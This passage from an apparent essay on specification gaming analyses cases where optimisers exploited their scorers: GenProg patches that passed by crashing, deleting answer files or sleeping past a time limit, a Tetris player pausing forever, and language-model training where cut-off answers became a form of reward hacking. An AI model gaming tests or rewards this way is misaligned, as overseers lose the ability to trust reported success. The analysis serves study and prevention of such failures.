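The rule that turned these crashes into wins is reasonable. Student programs often crash because of their own bugs, and an organiser needs a result for every game. If crashing carried no penalty, a program facing certain defeat would do better to crash than to play on.

The rule assumes, though, that a program causes its own crashes. In a game, each program's input comes from its opponent, so the rule can reward a player for sending input that crashes the other.

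The problem is worse when a search uses the same rule as its fitness function. *Neuroevolution of Collective Systems* observes that a general goal such as the number of games won barely constrains how a candidate achieves it, and that the signal may be too weak for much progress. Early in a search, most networks lose nearly every game, so a network that crashes its opponents on the first move would stand out immediately without having any skill at the game.

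The chapter also warns that when candidates compete with each other, fitness can rise simply because some exploit weaknesses in the current opponents. It recommends also testing candidates against a collection of earlier opponents. This is good advice when a player has found a flaw in one opponent, but it wouldn't have helped here, because opponents of any strength would crash if they all stored the board in a growing array.

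### Three possible repairs

An organiser could void any game that ends in a crash, but how well this works depends on how void games are scored. If they count as draws, the distant move still earns half a point each time, which is more than a bad player would get honestly, and a losing program can gain half a point by crashing itself. If the organiser drops them from the record, a losing program can erase its defeats by crashing.

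Giving both sides zero removes both of these rewards, but a player can still spoil a rival's result by crashing one of the two programs. That matters in a tournament, where players compete for rank, but much less in a search against fixed opponents, whose scores nobody uses. So zero for both sides is a decent rule for training games, even if it is a poor one for the final. However, a good candidate loses points whenever an opponent crashes for reasons unrelated to the candidate.

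Bounding the coordinates deals with this exploit more directly. People usually play five-in-a-row, also called gomoku, on the same board as Go, as *A Scalable Neural Network Architecture for Board Games* notes. The standard Go board has 19 lines each way, or 361 points, and no program will run out of memory storing that. But bounding the board would have made the assignment easier, because coping with an unbounded board was part of the problem.

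A milder limit would require each stone to go within, say, ten squares of one already on the board. After 100 moves the stones could then span at most 991 squares in either direction, and an array that size takes less than 1 MB. Players would lose almost no useful moves. The referee could also clearly assign blame, since naming a square 8,000 away would be an illegal move. But somebody has to think of the danger first, and a limit on coordinates doesn't stop an input that crashes an opponent in some other way.

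Separate memory limits would not have changed the result of the memory exhaustion attack in the Texas tournament. They stop one player from using up memory that the other needs, and they protect the referee, which matters because in program repair some candidates used so much memory that the search itself was killed. But in the tournament, the victim programs requested the memory themselves, so each would have hit its own limit, crashed and forfeited as before. An announced limit might still have helped indirectly, by prompting students to ask what their programs would do when they reached it.

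### Whether it was a fair win

The student had a good case for keeping the wins, since a programming competition can reasonably reward software that doesn't crash. The assignment specified an infinite board, so a move thousands of squares away was legal. The other students knew this and chose to store the board in a way that couldn't handle such moves. In *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) distinguish accidental failures, which nobody could reasonably have foreseen, from negligent ones, which somebody could have. By that standard, a five-in-a-row program's crash on a legal move looks negligent.

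Lehman and colleagues complicate this defence by saying that the network could request "non-existent moves", although every square exists on an infinite board. They may mean only that the squares lay outside the array an opponent had stored so far, in which case the moves were legal. But if the tournament software had its own limit, the moves were illegal, and the referee should have rejected them before any opponent tried to store them. The first reading fits the rest of the account better, since the opponents did try to make room for the moves.

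If the moves were legal, the tournament result can stand as a ranking of the submitted programs. But the search used the same score to find networks that play five-in-a-row well, and wins by forfeit were misleading evidence of that.

The scorer swap confirms this. If the opponents chose the same moves as before but stored the board as a list of occupied squares, they would be no better at the game, yet the distant move would stop winning. The wins therefore came from how the opponents stored the board, which makes this case an attack on the scorer. A network that exploited a flaw in an opponent's strategy would keep winning after the swap, however weak the opponent was, because the flaw would still be there.

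None of this shows that the student cheated, which would depend on whether the student understood, before entering the network, why it was winning. From the win count alone, the network would have looked like a very strong player. A student who knew the reason could have fixed the output units or warned the class.

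## Making a failed test count as a pass

In one of GenProg's experiments, a program that crashed on every test passed them all, whereas a program that crashed in the Texas tournament lost the game. Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, listed this and several other mishaps in a 2013 keynote talk, and his slides are still the most direct source for most of these stories. In some cases the tests checked too little, and in others the candidate program damaged the system that was testing it.

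### How GenProg builds a patch

*GenProg*, a 2012 paper by Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, is the main description of the GenProg tool for repairing C programs. Two of the design choices it explains affect how the search goes wrong.

As in the assembly-code experiments, GenProg only deletes, swaps or copies code already in the program, but it works on whole statements. It chooses each operation with equal probability. The idea behind copying is that a programmer who forgot a check in one place probably wrote it correctly in another.

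GenProg uses weights to steer its edits towards the bug. A statement that runs only during the failing test gets a weight of 1. One that also runs during a passing test gets a weight of 0.01 or zero, so GenProg seldom or never changes it. It doesn't edit statements that the failing test doesn't reach.

In the 2012 experiments, each positive test was worth 1 point and the negative test 10. Most programs had between two and six positive tests, so the score showed little about what a program could do. Across 100 runs on each of 16 programs, GenProg found a passing patch 77% of the time. It then removed every edit that didn't affect the test results, leaving patches that averaged about five lines. This makes a patch easier to read, but it also means that GenProg chooses which edits to keep based only on the tests.

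### Passing by doing less

MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluated GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's patch made the program output an empty list every time.

An empty list passes a check for order because it contains no number smaller than the one before it. A list containing only 5 would also pass, and so would the list 1, 2, 3, whatever the input. To rule these out, the test must also require the output to contain exactly the numbers in the input.

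GenProg produced a similar result when it repaired nullhttpd, a small web server. Browsers send a web server GET requests to fetch pages and POST requests to submit data, such as a completed form. A POST request includes the length of its data, and nullhttpd used that number without checking it. An attacker could send a negative length, make the server write past the end of a memory buffer, and take control of the server. GenProg had five positive tests, such as fetching the home page, and one negative test that carried out the attack. Its patch removed the server's ability to handle POST requests.

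The way GenProg chooses its edits made this outcome likely. None of the positive tests used POST, so the code for POST ran only during the attack. GenProg therefore gave that code the full weight for mutation, and breaking it didn't lower the score. GenProg is also much more likely to delete a statement than to insert the right one. In a program with 5,000 statements, when GenProg picks a statement in the POST code to change, it deletes that statement one time in three but inserts a particular statement from elsewhere only one time in 15,000. Several insertions might fix the bug, but several deletions would also stop the attack.

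According to Weimer, adding a sixth test produced a high-quality repair. The tests that Le Goues and colleagues describe in 2012 include POST requests. With these tests, GenProg produced a patch that sent POST requests through another part of the server, which handled submitted data and checked its length properly. The patch differed from the developers' fix, but it closed the hole and kept the feature.

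The empty list and the server without POST passed because the people who wrote the tests had misstated their goals, so neither was an attack on the scorer. Even a faultless checker for sorted order would accept an empty list, and even a faultless run of the original six tests would pass a server without POST. Weimer compared the tool to a child who gets into the bathtub and then objects that nobody mentioned washing.

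### A crash that counted as a pass

Some test suites contained mistakes. In a large open-source program, Weimer found a test that passed only before 31 December 2012. Another test generated a random identifier starting with 999 but, because of a typo, checked that it started with 9996. If the fourth character is a random digit, a correct program passes this test one time in ten.

A human developer who saw this test fail would probably run it again and then look for the typo. An automated search can instead accept a program that passes by luck. Suppose GenProg tries to fix a program that failed this test, and 12 of the first 40 candidates, the usual 30% or so, contain only harmless changes. Each of the 12 has a 10% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. GenProg would then report a harmless edit as the fix, although the program never had the bug.

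Crashing programs passed because of a mistake in the code that read the test results. GenProg was trying to repair the interpreter for PHP, a language widely used on websites. GenProg's wrapper started PHP's own test harness and read its result. Weimer reports that the wrapper and the harness differed in how they unpacked the number that Unix returns when a program ends. As a result, a candidate that always crashed with a segmentation fault, an error in which a program tries to use memory it isn't allowed to access, registered as a pass.

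The example below uses the Linux layout of that number, the status word. The lowest seven bits give the signal that killed the program, if one did. The next bit records whether the system saved a copy of the program's memory. The eight bits above that hold the exit code, which by convention is 0 for success. Shifting the number right by eight bits extracts the exit code and discards the bits below it.

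| What happened | Status word | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| The program ended normally with exit code 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The program ended normally with exit code 1 | 256 | 1 |
| Signal 11 (segmentation fault) killed the program | 11 | 0 |
| Signal 11 killed it and the system saved its memory | 139 | 0 |

A program killed by a signal never returns an exit code, so the exit-code bits of its status word contain 0, the same as for a success. A careful wrapper checks for a signal before it reads the exit code, or accepts only a status word that is entirely 0.

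In his talk, Weimer left open whose fault the disagreement was. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) later printed the relevant lines of GenProg's wrapper. The code shifted the status right by eight bits and accepted the candidate if the result was zero.

Patches could also pass by disrupting the test script. PHP's developers had written the script in PHP, and GenProg ran it with the patched interpreter being tested. If a patch crashed the interpreter, the script stopped too, and the wrapper read a zero. The wrapper also read a zero if a patch made the script exit with code 0 even though a test had failed.

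Both are attacks on the scorer, since a correct scorer would have recorded the failures. Neither required the candidate to change a file or interfere with another program. Random edits could also easily cause the crash, because many more edits break an interpreter than fix a given bug in it. A candidate that crashed immediately would get a perfect score, and GenProg would stop and report it as the repair.

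Before the search, GenProg runs a sanity check to confirm that the original program compiles, passes the positive tests and fails the negative ones. Weimer says this check catches a large fraction of the early difficulties in reproducing bugs. But it tests the scorer only on the original program. If that program fails by ending with exit code 1, a wrapper with the shifting fault reports every result correctly during the check, and the fault has no effect until a candidate crashes.

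### Deleting the answers

The candidate that deleted its answer file went further, because it changed the scoring apparatus instead of exploiting it as it was. The two accounts of this case differ about what went wrong.

On Weimer's slide, the candidate deletes the trusted output and prints nothing. Lehman and colleagues describe a fitness function that rewarded a small difference between the output and the target files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, though inspection showed that their programs were still broken. One candidate had deleted all the target files when it ran, so the test code gave it and its peers perfect scores.

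Both Weimer and Eric Schulte, who led the work on assembly code, are co-authors of the later account, so both versions are firsthand. The slide may just be a shorter telling. Taken literally, though, the two versions imply different faults in the test code. The standard Unix tool diff, which compares two files and lists their differences, can illustrate both. If one file is missing, diff prints an error message on a separate channel and lists no differences. A test that passes whenever the list is empty would then pass every candidate, whatever its output, as in the 2018 account. But diff also has an option to treat a missing file as an empty one. With that option, only a candidate that output nothing would pass, as on the slide. Neither account gives the test code, names the program under repair, or explains how rearranged instructions came to delete a file.

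If the peers did pass, the problem was worse than the slide suggests. Suppose GenProg scores all 40 candidates before looking for a winner, and the deletion happens while it is scoring the tenth. The tenth candidate and the 30 after it all get perfect scores, but only the tenth contains the deletion, so the search could easily return one of the others. A researcher who read that patch would find nothing in it about files, and would have to work out that a different program had caused the result.

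GenProg's clean-up step removes edits that make no difference to the test results. With the target files gone, no edit makes any difference, so unless someone restored the files first, the clean-up would remove every edit in the winning patch and return the original faulty program as the repair.

Le Goues, Holtschulte and colleagues warn of the opposite problem in *The ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*: one bad candidate can make every later one appear to fail. Some large programs generate part of their own source code while they are being built, and a broken candidate may leave malformed files behind for the next. The search would then throw away good candidates. This kind of damage is probably harder to notice, because there would be no suspiciously perfect score to investigate.

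### Candidates that damaged the search

Other candidates did more harm but, as far as the slides show, gained nothing by it. Some killed the parent shell, the program that had launched them. Some requested memory in an endless loop until Linux began killing processes, sometimes including GenProg, to free memory. Others slept forever to escape a limit on processor time. Some sent the developers so many emails that Amazon, whose rented computers ran the experiments, warned the team that it looked like a spammer.

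A few candidates got stuck before testing began. Building a language interpreter often involves running a partly finished version to produce the rest, and a mutation can put an endless loop into that version. Weimer's team had prepared for endless loops in the tests but not in compilation.

An attack on the scorer succeeds only if it gets a high score, and Weimer doesn't report one for the candidates that killed the shell or used up the memory. They did the most damage, but that doesn't make them the most successful attacks. A candidate that crashes GenProg itself leaves no offspring, because the search that would have copied it has stopped. Killing only the shell could raise a candidate's score if the wrapper treated a missing result as a pass, but there is no evidence that this happened. Selection favours interference that leaves the scorer running and makes it return a better number.

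### What the reported repairs were worth

Weimer's slides show that these failures happened, but not how often. The best evidence of their frequency is the study by Qi and colleagues, who re-examined GenProg's most famous result. In 2012, GenProg's developers reported repairing 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs, at a cost of $8 each. The project's web page, squaresLab's *Evolutionary Program Repair*, still gives this figure.

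Qi and colleagues downloaded the published patches and those of two related tools, RSRepair (which uses random search instead of evolution) and AE (which searches deterministically). They applied each patch, recompiled the program, ran it on the inputs from the original tests, and called the patch plausible if every output was correct. A plausible patch can still be wrong on other inputs, so they analysed each one to decide whether it fixed the defect.

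| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Plausible patches | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Plausible patches that only delete functionality | 104 | 37 | 22 |
| Defects that the developers reported as repaired | 55 | 24 | 54 |
| Defects with at least one plausible patch | 18 | 10 | 27 |
| Defects with at least one correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 |

For 37 of the 55 defects that GenProg reportedly repaired, no patch gave correct output even on the inputs GenProg had used for testing. Only 2 of the 105 defects had a correct patch.

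Qi and colleagues traced the implausible patches to weak proxies, tests that check an easier property instead of correct output. The clearest example is libtiff, a library for handling TIFF image files. Of its 78 test scripts, 73 checked only that the program ended with exit code 0 and did not check the image it produced. As far as Qi and colleagues could establish, libtiff's own developers had written these scripts. GenProg had reported 155 patches for libtiff, and 137 of them gave wrong output.

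The plausible patches mostly failed in the same way as the web server without POST. For example, if a test suite includes a case where a safety check fires wrongly but none where it needs to fire, a patch can pass every test by removing the check. One such patch for libtiff brought back a security hole that let a remote attacker run code on the user's machine. Other patches left programs unable to do ordinary work, such as decompressing files.

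To find out how much the evolutionary search contributed, the team built a tool called Kali that can do little except remove functionality. It deletes code, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or makes a function return early. It had fewer than 1,700 candidates to try for each defect, compared with tens of thousands for the other tools, which could move code around freely. Kali found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, at least as many as any of the other tools found on this benchmark.

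These results need to be read with some care because two of the paper's four authors, Fan Long and Martin Rinard, were developing competing repair tools at the time. The benchmark was also harsher than it looks, because 36 of the 105 "defects" turned out to be deliberate changes to what a program did, with no bug to fix. But the main findings don't rest on the team's opinion, because for every patch they called incorrect, they published a test case that the patched program fails. They also cite a separate study of Java programs, which examined 42 plausible patches from GenProg, Kali and another tool and found only 8 that were undoubtedly correct.

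### Better tests and no repairs

Weimer had dealt with the sorting program and the web server by adding tests, and Qi and colleagues tried the same remedy on the benchmark. They corrected the PHP harness and made the 73 libtiff scripts check the images or information about them. They also added tests that exposed the plausible but incorrect patches. Then they reran GenProg on every combination of defect and random seed that had produced an incorrect patch.

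The first reruns produced 13 new patches for two defects, and all 13 were wrong. The team added two more tests to expose them and ran GenProg again, and it produced no patches.

GenProg may have been unable to construct the right patches, since it only rearranges existing statements. A newer tool from the same group could construct correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg could construct only 3 of those patches. GenProg may also have been unable to find patches that it could construct. Most of the defects had a single negative test, so there were no intermediate scores to guide the search from the original program to a complete repair. RSRepair reportedly found patches faster than GenProg by searching at random, which suggests that the evolution wasn't helping much.

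The web server, nullhttpd, was a more favourable case. Its code already contained a correct length check elsewhere, so a real repair was available once a new test ruled out the deletion. Opinions still seem to differ about the quality of the patch. Qi and colleagues looked at 11 defects from GenProg's earliest papers and accepted the patches for only two. Both were in programs of under 30 lines, which excludes nullhttpd, a program of thousands of lines.

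The share of false passes in any search therefore depends on the task as well as the scorer. If a correct solution is easy to find, the search may find it before it finds a loophole. If the search can't reach a correct solution, any candidate that passes is a false pass, even if the loophole is small. GenProg's users ran it on hard bugs with a scorer that accepted a clean exit or even a crash, so a high rate of reported repairs should have been a warning.

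### Are weak proxies attacks on the scorer?

Whether a libtiff candidate that passed with the wrong image had attacked the scorer depends on what we take the rule to be. If the rule was "end with exit code 0", the scripts applied it correctly, and whoever wrote them had misstated the goal. If the rule was "produce the right image", the scripts applied it badly, and the candidate had attacked the scorer.

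The narrower reading fits libtiff better. Its developers chose to check the exit code, and the scripts read that code correctly. Qi and colleagues had to add comparisons to make the scripts check more, which amounts to writing a different rule. In 2012, Le Goues and colleagues also defined a repair as a patch that makes a program pass its tests. The libtiff patches meet this definition, because those tests required only the right exit code.

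PHP's tests compared outputs and correctly failed the patches that crashed, but GenProg's wrapper misread those failures as passes. Qi and colleagues discuss this problem and misstated goals together as weak proxies, since in both the software looked only at an exit code. But the two need different fixes. The PHP fault was a bug with a definite right answer, and correcting it didn't require rethinking what a good patch is. The 37 defects without a plausible patch therefore include both attacks on the scorer and misstated goals.

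A weak proxy does resemble an attack in one way, because the same trick works on many tasks. A candidate that does nothing and exits cleanly passes those 73 libtiff scripts, whichever bug it was supposed to fix, whereas removing POST helps only with a bug in POST. Someone looking for the most damaging faults in a scorer should therefore treat a weak proxy as seriously as a broken one, even though the scorer works as written.

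### The GenProg authors' later view

The GenProg team had defended some deletions from the start. In 2012 Le Goues and colleagues described a PHP patch that closed a security hole by disabling single-character replacement in text. They argued that disabling a feature is often a legitimate response to a security threat, like putting a system into safe mode.

By 2015 the team had also tightened its tests. Le Goues and colleagues promised that no test in the ManyBugs benchmark, which contains 185 defects in nine programs, would pass a program that crashes at launch, and that testing one candidate would not affect the result of another. They warned about a common kind of test that passes if a known bad string is absent from the output, which means that a program with no output passes. The clean-up was still incomplete when Qi and colleagues submitted their paper. The wrapper no longer accepted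 crashes, but the benchmark's libtiff scripts still checked only the exit code.

In their 2025 retrospective, Le Goues and colleagues accept that tests are only a partial specification, so a program can always pass them without doing everything its users want. But they think researchers now judge patches too strictly by comparing each one with the developers' fix. Their example is openldap, a directory server that attackers could crash with a malformed request. GenProg's patch removed a faulty loop, and the server could then handle only 127 kinds of data tag instead of an unlimited number. Since openldap defines only about 30, the patched server behaves the same in practice as one with the developers' fix.

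They make a similar case for the PHP patch that disabled a text feature. The team had replayed 12,000 past PHP requests to a web server, and the share of replies that changed by even one byte was not statistically different from zero. They conclude that deleting a feature may be acceptable when a vulnerability is severe and no human operator is available. They also say that GenProg mattered most because it showed that a program could generate useful patches for real software at all.

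These are good arguments against treating every deletion as worthless. A patch that turns off a rarely used feature can be useful for a night or a weekend if someone knows what it turned off. But the arguments apply to patches that give the right output on the tested inputs and might be wrong on others. The retrospective doesn't discuss the misread crashes in PHP or the scripts that ignored libtiff's images, where the patched programs were already wrong on the tested inputs.

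## Avoiding a loss by pausing or never finishing

In 2013 a program playing Tetris on a simulated Nintendo console paused the game just before it would have lost, and never resumed it. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes the system in full, including the values of its constants. The system was real, although the paper came out on 1 April at a conference for comic research.

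The system consists of two programs, Learnfun and Playfun. Learnfun uses a recording of a person playing a game to identify which numbers in the console's memory tend to rise. Playfun then searches for button presses that make those numbers rise. Neither program uses the game's picture or sound.

### Learning what counts as progress

The console has 2,048 bytes of general memory, each holding a number from 0 to 255. Games usually store each important value at a fixed location. Super Mario Bros., for instance, has one byte for the number of lives, one for the current world and one for the level. Murphy assumed that winning always involves some value going up.

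A single byte often can't show progress. In Mario, level 2-1 comes after level 1-4, so the level byte drops from 4 to 1 as the player advances. Learnfun therefore uses lexicographic orderings, which compare lists of bytes the way a dictionary compares words. A later byte counts only if all the earlier ones are equal, so 2-1 ranks above 1-4 when the world byte comes before the level byte.

Learnfun builds each list one byte at a time, adding a byte only if the list's value still never falls during the stretch of play it is analysing. It makes 50 lists from the whole recording. It also makes lists from short stretches and from widely spaced frames, because a useful value such as Mario's position can dip for a moment.

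Learnfun then gives each ordering a weight by ranking all the values the ordering took during the recording and subtracting the rank of the first value from the rank of the last. An ordering that starts at its lowest value and ends at its highest gets a weight close to 1. Both the player's score and any clock the game keeps in memory fit that description. For Tetris, Murphy found orderings that looked like frame counters and rose perfectly smoothly throughout the recording.

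### Choosing a sixth of a second at a time

Playfun runs the game on an emulator, software that imitates the console and can save and restore its exact state. The game shows 60 frames a second, and playfun chooses button presses 10 frames at a time. It builds these sequences of presses from motifs, 10-frame pieces of the human's recorded input, and uses common motifs more often.

The program keeps 40 "futures", planned sequences of button presses between 50 and 800 frames long, or roughly 1 to 13 seconds. Each round goes like this:

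1. Take the first 10 frames of each future as a candidate for the next move, adding random motifs if there are duplicates.
2. Play each candidate from the current position, follow it with each of the 40 futures, and compare the memory at the end with the memory at the start.
3. Commit to the candidate with the best results.
4. Drop the 5 worst futures, replace 7 other poor ones with altered copies of the best, and extend any that have become too short.

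The search simulated 1,600 continuations for every sixth of a second of play. An hour of computation on a fast desktop computer produced about 16 seconds of the game.

The scoring in step 2 is optimistic. Futures in which the orderings rise add to a candidate's score, and the others don't reduce it, because playfun can pick a good future later.

The program began stalling while Murphy was still tuning it. Sometimes the motif "press no buttons" became so common that all 40 futures consisted of waiting. Waiting usually improves some ordering, because the game counts frames and moves a cursor through its music even when the player does nothing. Murphy responded by limiting the weight of any one motif and keeping a few futures completely random.

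### Two pauses

In both Bubble Bobble and Tetris, a player has to press the start button to get through the opening screens, so the recordings and the motifs taken from them included those presses. Once play begins, the same button pauses the game.

Bubble Bobble is a game about a dinosaur that traps monsters in bubbles. On the dinosaur's last life, playfun paused when the position was bad and stayed paused for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds. The search continued while the monsters stood still, for about 100 rounds, enough to discard some 500 futures and overwrite another 700. When a good future came up by chance, playfun unpaused, played it, and killed three monsters in quick succession. It got further in the game than the human recording had.

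In Tetris, Murphy's program playfun first went in and out of the menus for several seconds, then stacked the pieces in a way he calls worse than random. Placing a piece earns a few points, so the search favoured dropping pieces quickly over fitting them together, and it cleared no lines. When the next piece was about to end the game, playfun paused and left it paused, which avoided the loss but did not improve its position.

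Popular accounts have portrayed this as a machine's unwillingness to lose. According to Cracked's *Tetris*, the AI "concluded" that it was best to pause and give up. The Dish's *The Turing Tetris* (2013) quotes the psychologist Gary Marcus, who says the memory locations that guide the program represent the player's score. If those locations had held only the score, pausing would have gained nothing. Even Murphy writes that the pauses in Bubble Bobble suggest the program "knows" its futures are bad.

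Playfun's behaviour in other games is good evidence that it wasn't trying to avoid losing, because it didn't preserve its lives. After finally completing a hard level of Mario, it jumped straight into the first pit of the next one. Murphy's explanation is that this set it back only one screen and that the objective didn't include lives. In Bubble Bobble it threw away its early lives, apparently because dying was a quick way back to the corner where the dinosaur reappears.

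### Why the pause scored well

Murphy suggests that a paused game probably looked like modest progress, because bytes such as the music cursor were still advancing. A toy version of Tetris shows how this could determine the choice of move. Suppose learnfun had found only three orderings, each a single byte with a weight of 1: the score, a frame counter and the music cursor. The table shows these bytes one second after each of three choices, assuming that the frame counter and music cursor keep advancing during a pause and that losing resets all three.

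| | Score | Frame counter | Music cursor | Orderings that rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 40 | 100 | 20 | |
| Play on and lose | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Pause | 40 | 160 | 35 | 2 |
| Play on and clear a line | 44 | 160 | 35 | 3 |

Clearing a line scores higher than pausing, so a search that finds a way to clear one will keep playing. If every continuation it finds ends in a loss, it will pause the game and keep it paused until it finds something better. It did so in Bubble Bobble, but in Tetris the stack had reached the top of the screen and there was probably nothing better to find.

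The counters matter because playfun doesn't subtract anything for a loss. If both counters froze during a pause, pausing and losing would tie at zero. If the scorer instead subtracted a point for each ordering that fell, losing would score −3, and pausing would score higher even with frozen counters.

The look-ahead also has to extend as far as the loss. A future that stopped before the last piece landed would make playing on look at least as good as pausing. For the same reason, the longest future has to last longer than the gap between Mario's death and his reappearance. Murphy notes that otherwise the program can't properly avoid death.

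### When stalling pays

In general, stalling wins when its small steady gain adds up to more than the best continuation the search has found. If stalling earns g at each step for T steps, and the best continuation earns C in total, the condition is

g × T > C

A program can sometimes gain a lot by never finishing. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the case of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that also gives points for hitting targets along the course. A program trained on the game's score found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there indefinitely, catching fire and hitting other boats, and scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

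A program may stall even when stalling gains no points, if playing on would lose them. In the Atari game Tennis, random play loses far more points than it wins, and *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* reports that programs learn not to serve. *Investigating Recurrence and Eligibility Traces in Deep Q-Networks* (2017) describes a player that traded shots until the timer ran out, with final scores between −24 and 0. Players in the same study that had a memory of earlier frames learned to win instead. A stall can therefore mean that the search is too weak to find anything better. Playfun, for example, was very bad at Tetris, so it had little to gain by playing on.

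Time does the rest. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, worked out an exact case for programs that learn by imitating an expert. Suppose each expert-like action earns a reward R, any other action earns nothing, and the episode ends when the task is done. One step from the end, finishing is worth R. Instead, the program can alternate between a useless action and an expert-like one for as long as it likes. If it values a reward one step away at γ times its full worth, the loop is worth

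R × (γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …) = R × γ / (1 − γ²)

This exceeds R whenever γ is above about 0.618. Most systems set γ close to 1, and at 0.99 looping is worth about 50 times as much as finishing.

### Programs that slept forever

Lehman and colleagues report that one project using GenProg limited the processor time each candidate could use, to stop runaway programs. GenProg then produced programs that slept forever, which used almost no processor time and so never reached the limit.

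Both stalls depend on one clock stopping while another continues. During the Tetris pause, the pieces stopped falling, but other counters probably kept running. The sleeping programs stopped using processor time while real time passed.

It is less clear whether sleeping helped the programs. Lehman and colleagues say that GenProg produced the sleeping programs "in response" to the limit, which suggests that selection favoured them. But a program that never ends has no test result until something stops it, and neither Lehman and colleagues nor Weimer report that one passed. The programs may simply have come from random edits that the limit failed to catch. GenProg only rearranges existing statements, so the original code presumably already contained a call to sleep.

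Sleeping would raise the score if another part of the test code eventually stopped waiting and recorded a success. Weimer advises test writers to check for this danger by asking, among other questions, whether an infinite loop can pass. The direct fix is to limit elapsed time as well as processor time.

### Answers that run out of room

Recent language models have shown a similar problem in training. In one common method, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. Each answer has a maximum length, and if the model reaches it before stating a result, the checker has nothing to mark.

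*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes tests of how to handle these cut-off answers when training a model to solve mathematics and coding problems. At the start of training, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens (pieces of words), the model failed to finish around 40% of its answers. In one experiment the team left these answers out of the calculation, since some might have been correct with more room. The share of cut-off answers then rose steadily. Accuracy improved among the answers that the model finished but fell overall. The team considered this a form of reward hacking.

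Stalling could happen because a wrong answer counted against the model whenever another answer to the same question was right, while an unfinished one was not penalized. On a question the model would probably get wrong, reaching the length limit was therefore the better result. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) found a related effect in coding models, whose outputs grew towards the limit faster when training ignored more of the cut-off answers. Ignoring only 30% of them produced growth about as fast as ignoring them all.

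### What kind of failure the pause was

Whether the Tetris pause counts as a success depends on the standard used. Murphy wanted a program that plays well, the game awards points, and Playfun maximised the learned objective, which is a weighted set of orderings.

The pause earned its score under the learned objective. Swapping in a faultless scorer with the same orderings would change nothing, because the same bytes would still rise. Neither would swapping in a faultless game world, because the pause button already worked as its designers intended. The pause is therefore a case of a misstated goal. It was also a legal move, but only in the sense that it broke none of the game's rules. It gained no points in the game itself, so there is no high score to explain.

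Nobody stated this goal, since learnfun derived it from a recording. One could therefore object that learnfun is a measuring instrument that wrongly counted a clock as progress, and that the pause exploited a fault in the scoring apparatus. The objection has some force, but repairing learnfun would still mean choosing a different rule, because the software held no correct measure of good play elsewhere that learnfun was failing to match. Using the points in memory would hardly have helped, because a paused game and a lost one end with about the same total.

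The sleeping programs come closer to attacking the scorer, because the time limit is part of the scoring apparatus and measured the wrong thing. But without evidence of a high score, they show only that a candidate could escape the limit.

Some stalls could go under more than one heading. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever, because the playing area had no edge. The researchers changed the environment by enclosing the area, and changed the scoring by penalising players for leaving it. According to the collection, the case would have fitted either category.

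### Ways to stop a stall

The obvious remedy for playfun is to ban the start button. Murphy was reluctant to do this because the method was meant to need no knowledge of any particular game. In *Learnfun and Playfun*, the summary of a conference talk, Murphy says the approach works on dozens of games without modification. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* similarly gives its players all 18 of the console's actions, even in games where some do nothing.

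A ban would also miss some cases. Playfun sometimes alters a future by swapping pairs of buttons, including start and select, so a recorded press of select could turn back into start. The program can also stall without pausing. In one Mario level it jumped up to a ledge for some coins and stayed there, bumping against a wall, until time ran out.

Murphy proposed letting playfun skip a turn instead, so that it could replace its futures without affecting the game. This would have served the same purpose as the pause in Bubble Bobble. In Tetris, playfun might well have skipped turns forever, so skipping would need a limit too.

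*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* recommends ending an Atari episode after five minutes without any reward. This deals with a tennis agent that never serves, but it wouldn't stop the boat in the lagoon, which keeps earning points. It also wouldn't stop playfun if a rise in the music cursor counted as a reward, so the limit has to depend on a reward that the program can't earn by stalling.

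Penalising every step discourages stalling, but it can reward any quick ending. Jena and colleagues found that programs with always-negative rewards settled on poor strategies when an episode could end in failure as well as success. In Tetris, a penalty for each frame could favour losing at once. Jena and colleagues propose rewarding expert-like actions and penalising the others equally, which makes their alternating loop worth less than finishing. An earlier method, *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), learns a separate reward for the state after the episode has ended, so that stopping no longer earns zero by default.

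The remaining option is to set a deadline and count unfinished work as a failure, as the final Skywork training did. In the first stage, the average answer shrank from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, while accuracy on a mathematics competition stayed similar when the model had ample room. *DAPO* (2025), which describes another training system, argues that such a rule can punish sound reasoning just for being long, and proposes a penalty that takes length into account.

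An agent can still have reasons to stall when there is a time limit. In *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks*, Mohan (2025) trained a simulated tennis player that at first kept defensive rallies going until it reached a limit of 750 steps. The fixes included a penalty for incomplete matches, larger penalties per step, and a rule that decided unfinished matches on sets, then games, then points. The final player won at least 98% of its test matches. But the published reward function still gives 0.05 for each shot that keeps a rally going, and defensive lobs made up more than 60% of the player's rally shots.

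## Giving the checker false evidence

GenProg's wrapper misread an accurate record of each PHP crash. A checker can also pass the wrong candidates when it reads its record correctly but the record is false or incomplete. Some candidates behaved differently during the test than outside it. Others stopped producing the data that the checker searched, submitted an answer that the scoring code had computed, or broke a rule only at points that nobody sampled.

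### Organisms that stopped replicating under test

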